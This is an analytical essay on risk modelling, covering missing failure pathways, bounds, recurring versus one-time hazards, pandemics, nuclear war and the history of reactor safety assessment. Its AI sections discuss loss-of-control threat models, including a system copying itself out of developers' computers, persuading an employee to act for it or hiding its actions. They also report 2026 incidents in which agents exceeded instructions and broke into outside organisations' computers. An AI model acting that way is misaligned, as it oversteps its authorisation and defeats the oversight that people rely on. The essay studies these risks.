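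Incidents are useful even without probabilities, because they reveal pathways that few people would have imagined. For example, hardly anyone drawing a fault tree from scratch would think of a training tape loaded at the wrong time. But incidents can reveal only pathways that events have already started down.

Slovic and colleagues list several kinds of pathway that experts tend to overlook, which an analyst could use as prompts. One is human error, as at Three Mile Island, where nuclear reactor operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the problem and took the wrong actions. Another is interaction between parts of a system. The designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. People may also respond badly to a safety measure. Dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain, so the average yearly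 damage can increase.

Analysts can also estimate how many routes they have missed, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams work separately. The first lists 20 routes, the second lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If it also found about half of all routes, its 15 imply a total of about 30. The two teams have 25 between them, so about five are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because teams that have read the same papers will think of the same routes and overlook the same ones. The method also doesn't show how dangerous the missing routes are.

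### A branch for everything else

Instead of searching for more routes, an analyst can add a catch-all pathway, a branch labelled "other" for everything not on the list. If the named pathways have a combined probability of 4%, and the unnamed ones make up a share u of the total, then

total = 4% / (1 − u)

| Unnamed share of the total | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 8% |
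| 90% | 40% |

An analyst who thinks the model's 4% covers at least half the risk should therefore put the total between 4% and 8%. That range is fairly narrow compared with the other uncertainties in these models. The estimate becomes unstable only when the analyst suspects that the model leaves out most of the risk.

Modellers have to choose this share, and the car experiment suggests that people will set it too low. The students with the first shortened tree gave "all other problems" 14%, which would raise the 4% to 4.7%. The correct share of 46.8% would raise it to 7.5%. A catch-all branch based only on judgment can therefore make a model look complete while adding far too little probability.

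For some hazards, historical records give a better estimate of the risk a model misses. Slovic and colleagues report that about one in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir is first filled. This figure covers all causes, including those engineers didn't foresee. If a fault tree for a typical dam gave one in 1,000, routes missing from the tree or mistakes about the listed ones would account for 70% of the risk. Engineers didn't usually calculate such probabilities. After the Teton Dam collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who had been certain that they had solved the problems that came up during construction. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes or for war between nuclear powers, so analysts can't calculate the missing share this way.

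A catch-all branch also changes how much a safety measure appears to achieve. Suppose a measure halves the risk from the named pathways, from 4% to 2%, but does not affect unnamed ones. If the catch-all branch adds 4% for unnamed pathways, the total risk falls from 8% to 6%, a reduction of a quarter rather than a half. Including the branch therefore makes measures that work whatever the cause, such as a containment building around a reactor, look more valuable relative to those that block one pathway.

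### A bound without a total

An analyst can also report that the probability is at least 4% and state what the model doesn't cover. This avoids inventing a number for the unknown, and it is enough for some decisions. If a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 2%, a reliable lower bound of 4% is enough to justify buying it, and finding another pathway would only strengthen the case. If the safeguard is worth buying only above 6%, the lower bound isn't enough to decide.

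The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines several of these approaches. Its guidance treats completeness as one of three main kinds of uncertainty in a risk assessment, along with the values of the inputs and the choice of model. The guidance separates what analysts know they have left out, such as earthquakes or accidents while a reactor is shut down, from what nobody has thought of.

An analyst who knows that a model omits a pathway can extend the model, limit the decision to what the model covers, or show that the omission is too small to matter. Suppose an earthquake strong enough to damage a plant happens once in a million years. Even if every such earthquake caused an accident, these earthquakes would add at most one accident in a million years. The analyst can calculate that upper limit without modelling how an earthquake would damage each pipe and pump.

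This doesn't work for a route that nobody has thought of. For those routes, regulators rely on safety margins, monitoring plants for unexpected problems, and defence in depth (several different layers of protection, so that an unforeseen failure of one doesn't lead directly to a disaster). In effect, they accept that the calculation is incomplete and require protection that doesn't depend on it. British planners, who had a single scenario for a large pandemic, had little protection of this kind.

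### AI models as lower bounds

Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify most of the ways a system could fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this assumption fits advanced AI poorly, because the same system can do many things for many people, and new versions can do things that earlier ones couldn't. Modellers therefore choose a small number of scenarios, and if these make up only a fraction of the danger, their risk estimates will be too low. The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on suggested that many current methods may in effect give only lower bounds on the risk.

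SaferAI's cyber models cover only nine of 560 possible combinations. Many of the rest were probably implausible or unimportant, so the nine may account for a much larger share of the risk than 9/560. But SaferAI preferred scenarios that resembled past attacks, which made the models less likely to include new kinds of attack that AI might make possible.

A lower bound is still useful for finding the largest known dangers and comparing defences against them, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a system is safe enough. Suppose a developer promises not to release a system if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is above 1%. If the model's named pathways add up to 2%, and the estimates are sound, the system has crossed the threshold. If they add up to 0.4%, the developer can't conclude that the system is below it. Jackson and colleagues write that setting or enforcing thresholds may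 require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates.

The developer could recast this as a question about how much of the risk comes from unnamed pathways. If the named pathways contribute 0.4%, the total stays below 1% only if unnamed ones make up less than 60% of the risk, and if the named pathways contribute 0.9%, that limit falls to 10%. Experts may find it easier to say whether a model has missed more than half the risk than to estimate the risk itself, although they would probably underestimate what is missing, as the mechanics did. There are also no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Jackson and colleagues say that coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, where researchers have detailed catalogues of attacks, and that it is harder still to map the ways people could lose control of AI.

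The current models may not be lower bounds, because a model can leave out many kinds of attack and still overestimate the damage from those it includes. For example, SaferAI's assumptions of unrestricted access and fixed defences can both make the estimated damage too high. Before treating a result as a lower bound, an analyst would need to check that the estimates for the listed pathways aren't inflated.

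Using several models, as the workshop recommended, helps only if the analyst combines them correctly. Suppose one model includes pathways A and B, at 1% each, and another includes B at 1% and C at 2%. Their totals are 2% and 3%, which average 2.5%. But if all the estimates are correct and the pathways rarely overlap, the total for A, B and C is about 4%. Jackson and colleagues say that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence. That is reasonable for the pathways the models share, but two models can also agree because both omit the same pathway.

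An upper bound requires a different kind of argument. If every route to a catastrophe depends on one condition, the catastrophe can't be more likely than that condition, even if nobody can list the routes. In Carlsmith's chain, for example, the catastrophe can't happen by 2070 unless it becomes possible to build the AI systems he describes, so his 65% for that step is an upper limit on the probability of the catastrophe.

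A developer would need a much lower limit than 65%. Suppose that a certain kind of catastrophe could happen only if an AI system copied itself out of the developer's computers, and that good evidence put the chance of this below 0.1%. The total chance of that kind of catastrophe would then also be below 0.1%, whatever the system might do afterwards. This limit depends on there being no other pathway to the catastrophe. If the system could cause the same harm by persuading an employee to act for it, the model would have left out a pathway and the limit would not hold.

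## Recurring hazards and one-time transitions

A model that lists every pathway can still mislead if it treats a one-time danger as one that recurs every year. An asteroid could hit the Earth in any year, so the cumulative chance of a hit grows until people can deflect one. A risky surgical operation is dangerous only while it happens and for a short time afterwards, however long the patient waited.

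Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls dangers like the asteroid "state risks", because they come from being in a particular state, and dangers like the operation "step risks", because they come from moving into a new one. Toby Ord, who helped write *Probing the Improbable*, kept the distinction in *The Precipice* (2020) but renamed step risks "transition risks". In plainer terms, state risks are recurring hazards and transition risks are one-time transitions. In an interview with Ord about the book, Fitch summarised the practical difference by saying that people should deal with recurring hazards as quickly as possible and with transitions as carefully as possible.

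Nuclear weapons have involved both a one-time transition and a recurring hazard. Before the first test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it wouldn't, and the test confirmed this, so the world faced that danger only once. The weapons themselves have been a recurring hazard since.

### How the risks add up

A constant 1% annual risk of disaster gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster in a century. Even a risk of one in a thousand a year, the figure Bunn uses to make this point about nuclear war, gives nearly 10% in a century and 63% in a thousand years. The risk from a one-time transition doesn't accumulate in this way. A 10% chance of disaster stays at 10% whether the transition comes next year or in fifty years, unless people use the time to change it.

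Over short periods, the two can look alike. Suppose one danger has a constant rate of 0.5% a year. Another comes from a transition that has a 5% chance of happening in any year until it does, and a 10% chance of ending in disaster when it happens. These are the chances that disaster has struck by a given year:

| Years | Recurring hazard | One-time transition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.0% |
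| 50 | 22% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 39% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10% |

It is hard to tell from a ten-year forecast alone whether the danger is a recurring hazard or a one-time transition. Spreading the 2022 tournament's estimates of extinction from AI evenly over the years to 2100, as in the comparison with the British cutoff, treats AI as a recurring hazard. If the danger comes from a single transition, continuing the same rate after 2100 would greatly exaggerate the risk.

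Recurring hazards and one-time transitions also differ in what people can learn from years without a disaster. Suppose an analyst thinks a recurring hazard is equally likely to have a rate of 3% or 0.3% a year. The chance of 66 safe years is 13% at the higher rate and 82% at the lower one, so after such a period the analyst should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 14%. If the analyst is instead unsure whether a future transition has a 30% or a 3% chance of disaster, 66 safe years before the transition don't change the odds, because those years would be safe in either case. They may still give indirect evidence, such as how well the people who will manage the transition have handled smaller problems.

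Even for a recurring hazard, a safe record is weaker evidence of low risk if the disaster would kill everyone, because anyone alive to check the record will find no extinction in it, whatever the rate was. This matters less for pandemics and nuclear wars, which would probably leave survivors to record them.

Ord told Fitch that measuring a probability of about 1% might take at least a thousand opportunities and ten bad outcomes, and even then the 95% range would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Existential catastrophes can't be measured this way because nobody could survive a series of them, so he would rely on the best available evidence and careful reasoning about what might happen. He admits that this approach could lead institutions to overreact.

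### Pandemics: a rate that changes

Pandemics are a recurring hazard with enough past cases to show how the rate has changed. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled records of 476 epidemics since 1600 and measured each one's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 killed 5.7 people per thousand per year.

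They estimated the severity and frequency of epidemics separately. For severity, they used only the 395 epidemics up to 1945, because vaccines and effective treatments cut many later ones short. The distribution has a long tail. Among the most severe epidemics, one that is ten times as intense is only about five times as rare.

Marani and colleagues treated this distribution as constant, but they found that the number of epidemics a year had varied ninefold. The expected wait for a pandemic at least as intense as the one in 1918 therefore depends on which period supplies the count:

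| Count of epidemics | Average wait | Chance per year | Chance over a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1918 | 91 years | 1.1% | 67% |
| 2000 to 2019 | 400 years | 0.25% | 22% |
| Three times the present rate | 127 years | 0.79% | 55% |
| Standard model with a constant rate | 235 years | 0.43% | 35% |

The standard model underestimates the risk for 1918 and overestimates it for today. The tripled rate allows for new diseases passing from animals to people more often, which Marani and colleagues link to environmental change. They cite a large increase in newly emerging diseases between 1940 and 2000, and think a similar increase could happen over the coming decades.

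Some of the variation probably comes from changes in record-keeping, especially in the early centuries. The estimate for today combines a recent count of epidemics with a pattern of severity from before 1945, so it does not account for most of modern medicine. No past pandemic was deliberately engineered. If engineering one becomes easier, the past rate will be too low, and no one could detect this from records of natural epidemics.

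COVID-19 shows how much an event's estimated frequency depends on how analysts classify it. When Marani and colleagues published their study, the disease was killing about 2.5 million people a year, an intensity they would expect about once in 59 years. But lockdowns and other measures had prevented many deaths. Modelling suggested that without them, some countries would have had up to eight times as many. Multiplying the world's deaths by eight lengthens the expected interval to 209 years, which gives a 38% chance of such a pandemic in a hundred-year lifetime. Since eight was the highest figure for certain countries, 209 years probably overstates how rare the pandemic was.

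### Nuclear war: is a constant rate good enough?

Nobody can count nuclear wars in this way. Hellman put the risk at about 1% a year by arguing that 10% was too high and 0.1% too low. His range runs from a third of a percent to 3% a year, which would give a person born today a 25% to 92% chance of experiencing a nuclear war over an 85-year life.

Hellman uses a constant rate even though he thinks the danger has varied enormously. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk from 1955 to 2021. That month was only 0.13% of the period, which would make its rate nearly 80 times the average. Nobody knows when the next month like that will come, so Hellman argues that a model of the future has to spread the risk evenly.

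He is mathematically right up to a point. The chance of a war over a long period depends only on the sum of the yearly rates. A century at 1% a year and a century with ten years at 10% and ninety at zero both give one expected war and a 63% chance of at least one. So it matters little for the risk over a lifetime that the model can't predict which years will be dangerous.

But the even spread does matter if the average is changing. If the annual rate starts at 1% and halves every twenty years, the total chance of a war never exceeds about 25%. The total risk from a recurring hazard that shrinks fast enough therefore has an upper limit, much like the risk from a one-time transition. If the rate doubles every twenty years instead, the past average soon becomes far too low an estimate of the current rate.

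Being unsure of a constant rate also affects long-run risk differently from knowing that the rate varies. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year, the average is still 1%, but the chance of a war within a century is 47% instead of 63%. At the higher rate, many of the extra wars would happen in centuries that already had one. Using only the average therefore overstates the long-run risk.

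Several recent changes could have raised the rate. Bunn notes that the United States and Russia have cut off almost all dialogue and that China's nuclear force has more than tripled. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that all three countries want to upgrade their arsenals, including with smaller weapons for regional wars. Kimball warns that a more dangerous period lies ahead without new restraints.

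AI could also change the rate, even if no AI system ever controls a weapon. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm them with information during a crisis. (Paul Slovic was one of the psychologists who tested people with the fault tree for a car.)

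The 2013 nuclear fault tree shows how much speed could matter. In a crisis, Russia's leaders have about 16 minutes to resolve an alarm that looks like a land-based attack, and there is a 1% chance that it remains unresolved when the time runs out. If faster weapons and faster decisions halved the time available, the chance would rise to 10%. If AI instead helped operators check alarms twice as quickly, the chance would fall to 0.01%. AI could therefore raise or lower the chance, depending on whether it speeds up the threat or the checking more.

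Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* describes a CNN investigation into a reported 2026 incident during the war with Iran, in which an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to turn the error into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when an official found the mistake. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgment, and a fight over the ship would still have been several steps from nuclear war, but the 2013 tree has no branch for a crisis that begins this way.

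Other developments may lower the rate. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report modest progress towards agreement that people must control the use of nuclear weapons, including a public statement by China and the United States in November 2024. They say that putting AI into nuclear operations is a low priority for the Pentagon, which is more interested in using it for intelligence, planning and office work. However, the mistake about the Chinese ship came from intelligence work, so keeping people in charge of the launch decision wouldn't have prevented it. Bunn adds that AI might help negotiators find ways out of a crisis.

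None of these sources gives a number for the change. Hellman's 1% is a reasonable rough figure for the decades since 1955, but using it for the next few decades assumes that the new dangers and safeguards will roughly cancel out.

### AI: a single passage or a rising rate?

Analysts disagree about whether to model the risk of AI catastrophe with a constant rate, or with a rate at all. Many descriptions of AI catastrophe involve a single transition in which developers build systems that people could no longer stop or correct, and the outcome depends on whether those systems behave acceptably. Carlsmith's six steps fit this description, since he estimates the chance that people permanently lose power by 2070, which can happen only once.

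In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to playing Russian roulette. People alive today will die of something, and a superintelligent AI might prevent many of those deaths. Considering only people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

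Suppose 1% of people die each year from causes that superintelligence would end, and building it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If developers go ahead now, the expected share of today's people who survive is 90%. If they wait ten years, about 90% of today's people will still be alive, so waiting would be worthwhile only if it removed practically all of the 10% risk. Someone who also counts future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk, because a catastrophe would prevent those generations from existing and a ten-year delay would barely affect them.

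The comparison with surgery also assumes that one operation is enough. If five developers each built such a system, each with an independent 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 41%. Each more capable generation of systems might also require another operation, and a long series of such transitions is hard to distinguish from a recurring hazard.

On the other reading, the danger grows with what AI systems can do and how widely people use them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, which happens in one sudden event, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms build up until society can't recover. Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligent AI would give people, including by making dangerous technologies easier to create. That danger would remain even after developers had learned to control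 their systems, because a perfectly obedient AI could still help someone make a weapon for as long as people had access to it.

Safe years are poor evidence on this reading too. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at a rate of 0.01% a year and doubles every two years. The total risk is only 0.9% over the first ten years, but 26% over twenty. The first decade would almost certainly pass without a catastrophe, so its safety would give little reason to expect a second safe decade.

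AI could also follow the pattern of nuclear weapons, with a dangerous transition and then a lasting hazard. If the transition has a probability q of disaster and leaves behind a constant rate x, the total risk after a further t years is

1 − (1 − q) × exp(−xt)

If the chance of disaster is 5% during the transition and 0.1% a year afterwards, the total risk through the following century is 14%. The transition accounts for about a third of that, so a developer who worked only on getting through it would leave the rest unaddressed.

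A recurring hazard with a rising rate describes current AI use better than a one-time transition does. Many developers release systems, replace them every few months, and recover from most failures. But if one system became able to prevent people from correcting it, the outcome might depend on that system alone, and the earlier failure rate would no longer be a good guide to the risk.

### Learning from events that go part of the way

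Reactor regulators also have too few disasters to estimate their frequency by counting, so they study precursors, events in which some but not all of the steps towards an accident happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme for this since 1979. When a plant reports a failure, analysts mark the failed parts in that plant's risk model and recalculate the chance of damage to the reactor core. They classify the event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

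The results can also give a rough estimate of the accident rate. Suppose a hundred reactors run for ten years and have 50 precursors, with an average 0.02% chance each of leading to core damage. That adds up to 0.01 expected accidents in 1,000 reactor-years, or one per 100,000 reactor-years, even though no accident has happened.

Precursors can also reveal a specific weakness. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and someone noticed the valve in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there hadn't received the warning from Ohio and made a similar mistake, but their reactor was at nearly full power, and part of the core melted.

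Hellman applies this reasoning to nuclear war. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an order from an American general because he feared it would lead to fighting with Russian troops. One of the two officers thought the risk was worth taking, so Hellman suggests 50% as a first estimate of the chance that the order would have been carried out. For steps that no real crisis has reached, he suggests using war games, some of which have ended in simulated nuclear war. Both sources are much weaker than a reactor's failure records. The 50% has the same weakness as his estimate for the Soviet submarine, and players in a war game may act differently than they would in a real crisis because they know that nobody will die.

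### Are the AI incidents of 2026 precursors?

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had done things nobody had authorised. In the most serious cases, agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into other organisations' computers.

These incidents resemble the early steps of a loss of control. The agents went beyond their instructions and got past barriers that developers had relied on, and some did damage before anyone stopped them. Each of these failures would matter more in a more capable system. The incidents also happened outside simulations, which answers the common objection that AI systems misbehave only in artificial scenarios. Before 2026, analysts had to guess whether an agent would ever attack an outside organisation without permission, but for that step they now only have to estimate how often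 it happens.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the incidents are precursors. Agents that break into a computer while trying to complete a hacking test are pursuing their assigned task by unintended means, which is different from seeking lasting power. Some of the incidents also depended on mistakes in the test setup. A developer can correct those mistakes, as an airline can replace a faulty part, and the danger may then be lower than before the incident.

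The stuck valve at Davis-Besse counted as a precursor because engineers knew which further failures would melt the core. There is no agreed list of the steps between an unauthorised break-in and a permanent loss of control. Suppose an analyst thinks three more barriers would have to fail, each with a 10% chance. If the failures are independent, the probability of a permanent loss of control is one in a thousand, just enough for a significant precursor by the reactor standard. If a system that could get past one barrier would probably get past the others too, the probability could be closer to one in ten. With six independent barriers instead of three, it would be one in a million. Analysts can't choose between these figures by studying the incidents alone.

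As with the Norwegian rocket, a near miss is also evidence that something worked. People noticed and contained the AI incidents, which is encouraging if future systems will be as easy to notice and contain. But a system capable enough to cause a catastrophe might hide its actions, and then the incidents people catch would come mostly from less capable systems.

How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on how likely they would have been if AI were going to remain controllable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that developers will eventually lose control, and that incidents like these were certain to happen first in that case. If the incidents had only a 50% chance of happening if control lasts, the person's estimate should rise to 18%. If they had a 90% chance, because careless testing of a new technology nearly always causes accidents, it should rise only to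 11%. People may therefore agree on all the facts about the incidents and still disagree about what they show.

Neither figure is a yearly rate. To estimate how often agents take unauthorised actions, analysts would also need to know how many agents developers ran, for how long, and how closely they monitored them. If developers had run ten times as many agents, a tenfold rise in incidents would not show a change in the agents' behaviour. Better monitoring would also raise the count by catching incidents that previously went unnoticed.

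Hellman has suggested that nuclear analysts could estimate and try to reduce the rate of major crises instead of the probability of war, since a major crisis has at least happened once. AI analysts could do the same with unauthorised actions by AI systems. If AI catastrophe is a recurring hazard with a rising rate, fewer such actions would probably mean less risk. If the danger comes from a one-time transition, developers could reduce these actions to almost zero and still know little about how the first system beyond their control would behave.

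## What governments and regulators did with the models

A government's response to a risk model depends only partly on how good the model is. The US Department of Homeland Security still uses probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to assess terrorism, despite a harsh 2008 review of its bioterrorism assessment. British planners kept most of their influenza percentages after the Covid-19 Inquiry. The most complete record comes from nuclear power, where the American regulator published a risk model in 1975, disowned part of it in 1979 and had made the model's methods routine by 1995.

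### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, had an official estimate of the worst possible reactor accident long before it had a credible estimate of its probability. A 1957 study for the AEC found that a major accident could kill 3,400 people. A 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had become larger (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

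The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to show that major reactor accidents were very unlikely. One contractor estimated one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation, or two a year if the country had 1,000 reactors. Another method put the yearly chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The highest estimate was 20 trillion times the lowest, and the AEC published none of them.

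In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again to estimate the risk of reactor accidents, using fault trees and event trees. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, wondered whether they should dare to begin before they knew how to do it. Commissioner James Ramey saw a chance to reassure the public and added a section comparing reactors with everyday dangers. Rasmussen had not yet done much of the fault-tree work when he gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects. They then approved the full study in May 1973.

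By the time he finished, Congress had replaced the AEC with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no duty to promote nuclear power. The executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) included these figures for an American's yearly chance of dying:

| Cause | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
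| Accidents at 100 nuclear reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

The first three figures come from counting deaths, mostly in 1969. The last comes from a model of accidents that had never happened, but the summary printed it in the same column. The summary also said that other disasters, such as fires, dam failures and earthquakes, were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. The stated uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities was a factor of five in either direction.

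Even if the nuclear estimate in that comparison were a hundred times too low, other disasters would still be a hundred times more likely. But the charts counted only deaths soon after an accident. They left out deaths from cancer years later because, according to a footnote, there were no comparable figures for other kinds of disaster.

The body of the study was less comforting than the summary. According to Wellock, the 1974 draft put the chance of an accident at one in 17,000, while experts had long assumed that the chance of a meltdown was one in a million. If the draft's figure applies to each reactor each year, 1,000 reactors would have a meltdown about every 17 years. The summary could still be reassuring because Rasmussen's team expected most meltdowns to do little harm outside the plant. The team also found that much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and multiple failures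 with a common cause, whereas regulators had concentrated on large, sudden pipe breaks.

### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study, and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings, particularly about the summary. In 1977 the NRC set up a group of seven specialists under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the fault-tree and event-tree method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more.

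Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as operators did during the Browns Ferry fire, and this pushed the estimate up. The team had also dealt badly with common-cause failures and might have missed some pathways to a meltdown, which pushed it down. Lewis and colleagues were certain only that the range of uncertainty was too narrow, and they couldn't say by how much.

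One member, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone had established. According to the executive summary, there had been about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the 3/n rule, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance per reactor is below 1.5%. That limit is about 250 times the figure of one in 17,000, so the case for the lower figure depended on the model.

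The electricity industry was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compares the group's findings with earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). It reports general agreement, but argues that the 1975 study most likely overstated the risk and could not have understated it by more than a factor of four. Walter Loewenstein of EPRI had been one of the seven reviewers who said that nobody could tell whether the study's estimate was too high or too low.

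Lewis and colleagues criticized the presentation more than the method. They found the calculations nearly impossible to follow, which made proper peer review difficult. They also found that Rasmussen's team had in some cases ignored or evaded good criticisms of the draft. They said the executive summary, by far the most widely read part, described the rest poorly and had "lent itself to misuse". They advised analysts who lacked data to map the possible accidents and state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify" anything beyond upper and lower bounds.

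### What the NRC withdrew

The NRC accepted these findings in a January 1979 statement, which an NRC lawyer, Stephen Lewis (1979), sent to a licensing appeal board that March. The commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary. They also said they did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable, though the NRC had called that estimate "objective and meaningful" in 1975. The statement also supported wider use of PRA.

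The public heard mainly about the withdrawal. The following week, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* said that opponents of nuclear power had received a psychological boost. Harold Lewis's group had found the danger from reactors to be much less certain than Rasmussen's team had said, but had not found it to be greater.

Before issuing the statement, the NRC had asked its staff how they had used the study. The staff found many documents that mentioned it, but only a few where it had played a substantive part in licensing. Three needed to be re-examined, including a safety target for reactors that fail to shut down and an assurance about the reliability of backup electrical power. It was harder to find out whether the study's low numbers had made people less worried. At least one staff member argued that reliance on the study had contributed to bad decisions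 and misleading statements to Congress.

The public rebuke affected the NRC's engineers more than the support for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) did. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's short history of the episode, Tom Murley, who later directed the agency's reactor office, recalls "a chilling effect on the staff".

### Three Mile Island and the return of PRA

The accident at Three Mile Island came two months after the statement. It was a small loss of coolant made worse by human error, the kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had identified as a major source of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting both problems in its research and regulation.

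The accident at Three Mile Island supported the study's list of dangers much more than its numbers. People were impressed that the study had identified the right weaknesses. But by early 1979 American reactors had operated for perhaps 400 reactor-years, made up of the 200 counted in the summary and those added since by about 50 plants. At the study's estimated rate of one meltdown in 17,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing one by then was only about 2%. The accident could have been bad luck, but taken alone it suggests that the estimate was too low.

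Both major investigations of the accident, the Kemeny and Rogovin studies, recommended wider use of PRA. By 1982 the NRC's chairman was calling it important for licensing, setting research priorities and planning inspections. In 1991 the NRC published an improved assessment of five plants, which it later called a turning point.

Its staff still used PRA unevenly. NRC (1994) reviewed these uses and called for better guidance, training and methods. The following year, the NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) made PRA part of ordinary regulation. The policy has four main points:

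- The NRC should use PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allow, alongside its traditional engineering rules and defence in depth.
- It should use PRA to remove unnecessarily strict requirements and, where appropriate, to support new ones.
- Assessments should be as realistic as practicable, with the supporting data open to public review.
- Its numerical safety goals should guide general rules for all plants, with allowance for uncertainty.

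Of the 17 organisations that commented on the draft policy, 12 explicitly supported greater use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). One feared that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would use PRA to deregulate, and another that PRA would become an extra layer of regulation. The NRC replied that the policy encouraged PRA without requiring it. It also accepted that plants' existing assessments varied too much in method and detail to be a complete basis for decisions, and it asked the industry to standardise them.

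The accident did the most to change minds, but the change in the method's purpose also mattered. The AEC had wanted a single number to show that reactors were safe, and the 1975 study couldn't support one. An engineer deciding whether to spend money on better valves or better training needs only a rough idea of whether valve failures or operator errors contribute more to the risk. The NRC could therefore adopt the method without ever restoring its endorsement of the study's overall risk estimate. By the 1990s, it also had far more operating experience, which gave it better failure rates to use in the trees.

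Wellock, who wrote both histories, is the NRC's historian, and his account ends more favourably than one by an opponent of nuclear power might. But he acknowledges that the study failed in its original aim, since public support for nuclear power declined throughout the 1970s.

### How American agencies assess nuclear war

Models of nuclear war have had no comparable success. Hellman's proposal prompted a National Academies study, and in its second phase the committee asked government agencies which methods they used. The Defense Department paid for the work, according to the National Academies. The committee included Gregory Parnell, one of the critics of the bioterrorism assessment.

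The committee's expanded public report of 2024 lists what it heard in seven months of classified meetings and some earlier briefings. Sorting the entries by their main method gives these totals:

| Main method | Nuclear war | Nuclear terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic models | 1 | 2 |
| Judgments based on intelligence reports | 4 | 1 |
| Analysis of how an adversary makes decisions | 2 | 0 |
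| War games and exercises | 1 | 1 |
| Structured techniques for intelligence analysts | 2 | 3 |
| Expert judgment | 1 | 1 |
| Rankings of materials or sites | 0 | 2 |
| Other methods | 2 | 1 |
| None (offices that use or contribute to others' work) | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 16 |

The National Academies committee warns that its lists aren't exhaustive, and some entries describe briefings by retired officials or people outside the American government. A few offices use more than one method. For example, one Joint Staff office relies mostly on intelligence but also runs war games.

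The only probabilistic entry for nuclear war refers to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's models of what happens after a weapon explodes, such as blast damage and ground shock, rather than the chance of a war. These models concentrate on immediate military effects and leave out economic and political ones, partly because no one has formally required the agency to model them.

The closest thing to an overall assessment is a tool at US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. Analysts there judge the risk that deterrence will fail for each nuclear-armed adversary, and they update the assessments daily. The head of the command sends a weekly summary to the defence secretary, and officials briefed the president on the assessments at least twice early in the war in Ukraine. No one has shown that the 2013 fault tree reached people who could act on it, as these assessments do.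 But the assessments are qualitative, and they exclude war caused by inadvertent or accidental launch, which Barrett and colleagues modelled.

American intelligence agencies also don't usually analyse how their own country's plans might affect an adversary. The long-standing legal and political reason is to keep intelligence services from monitoring their own government. But a false alarm becomes a war through the actions of both sides, so an assessment that covers only the adversary leaves out half of the 2013 tree.

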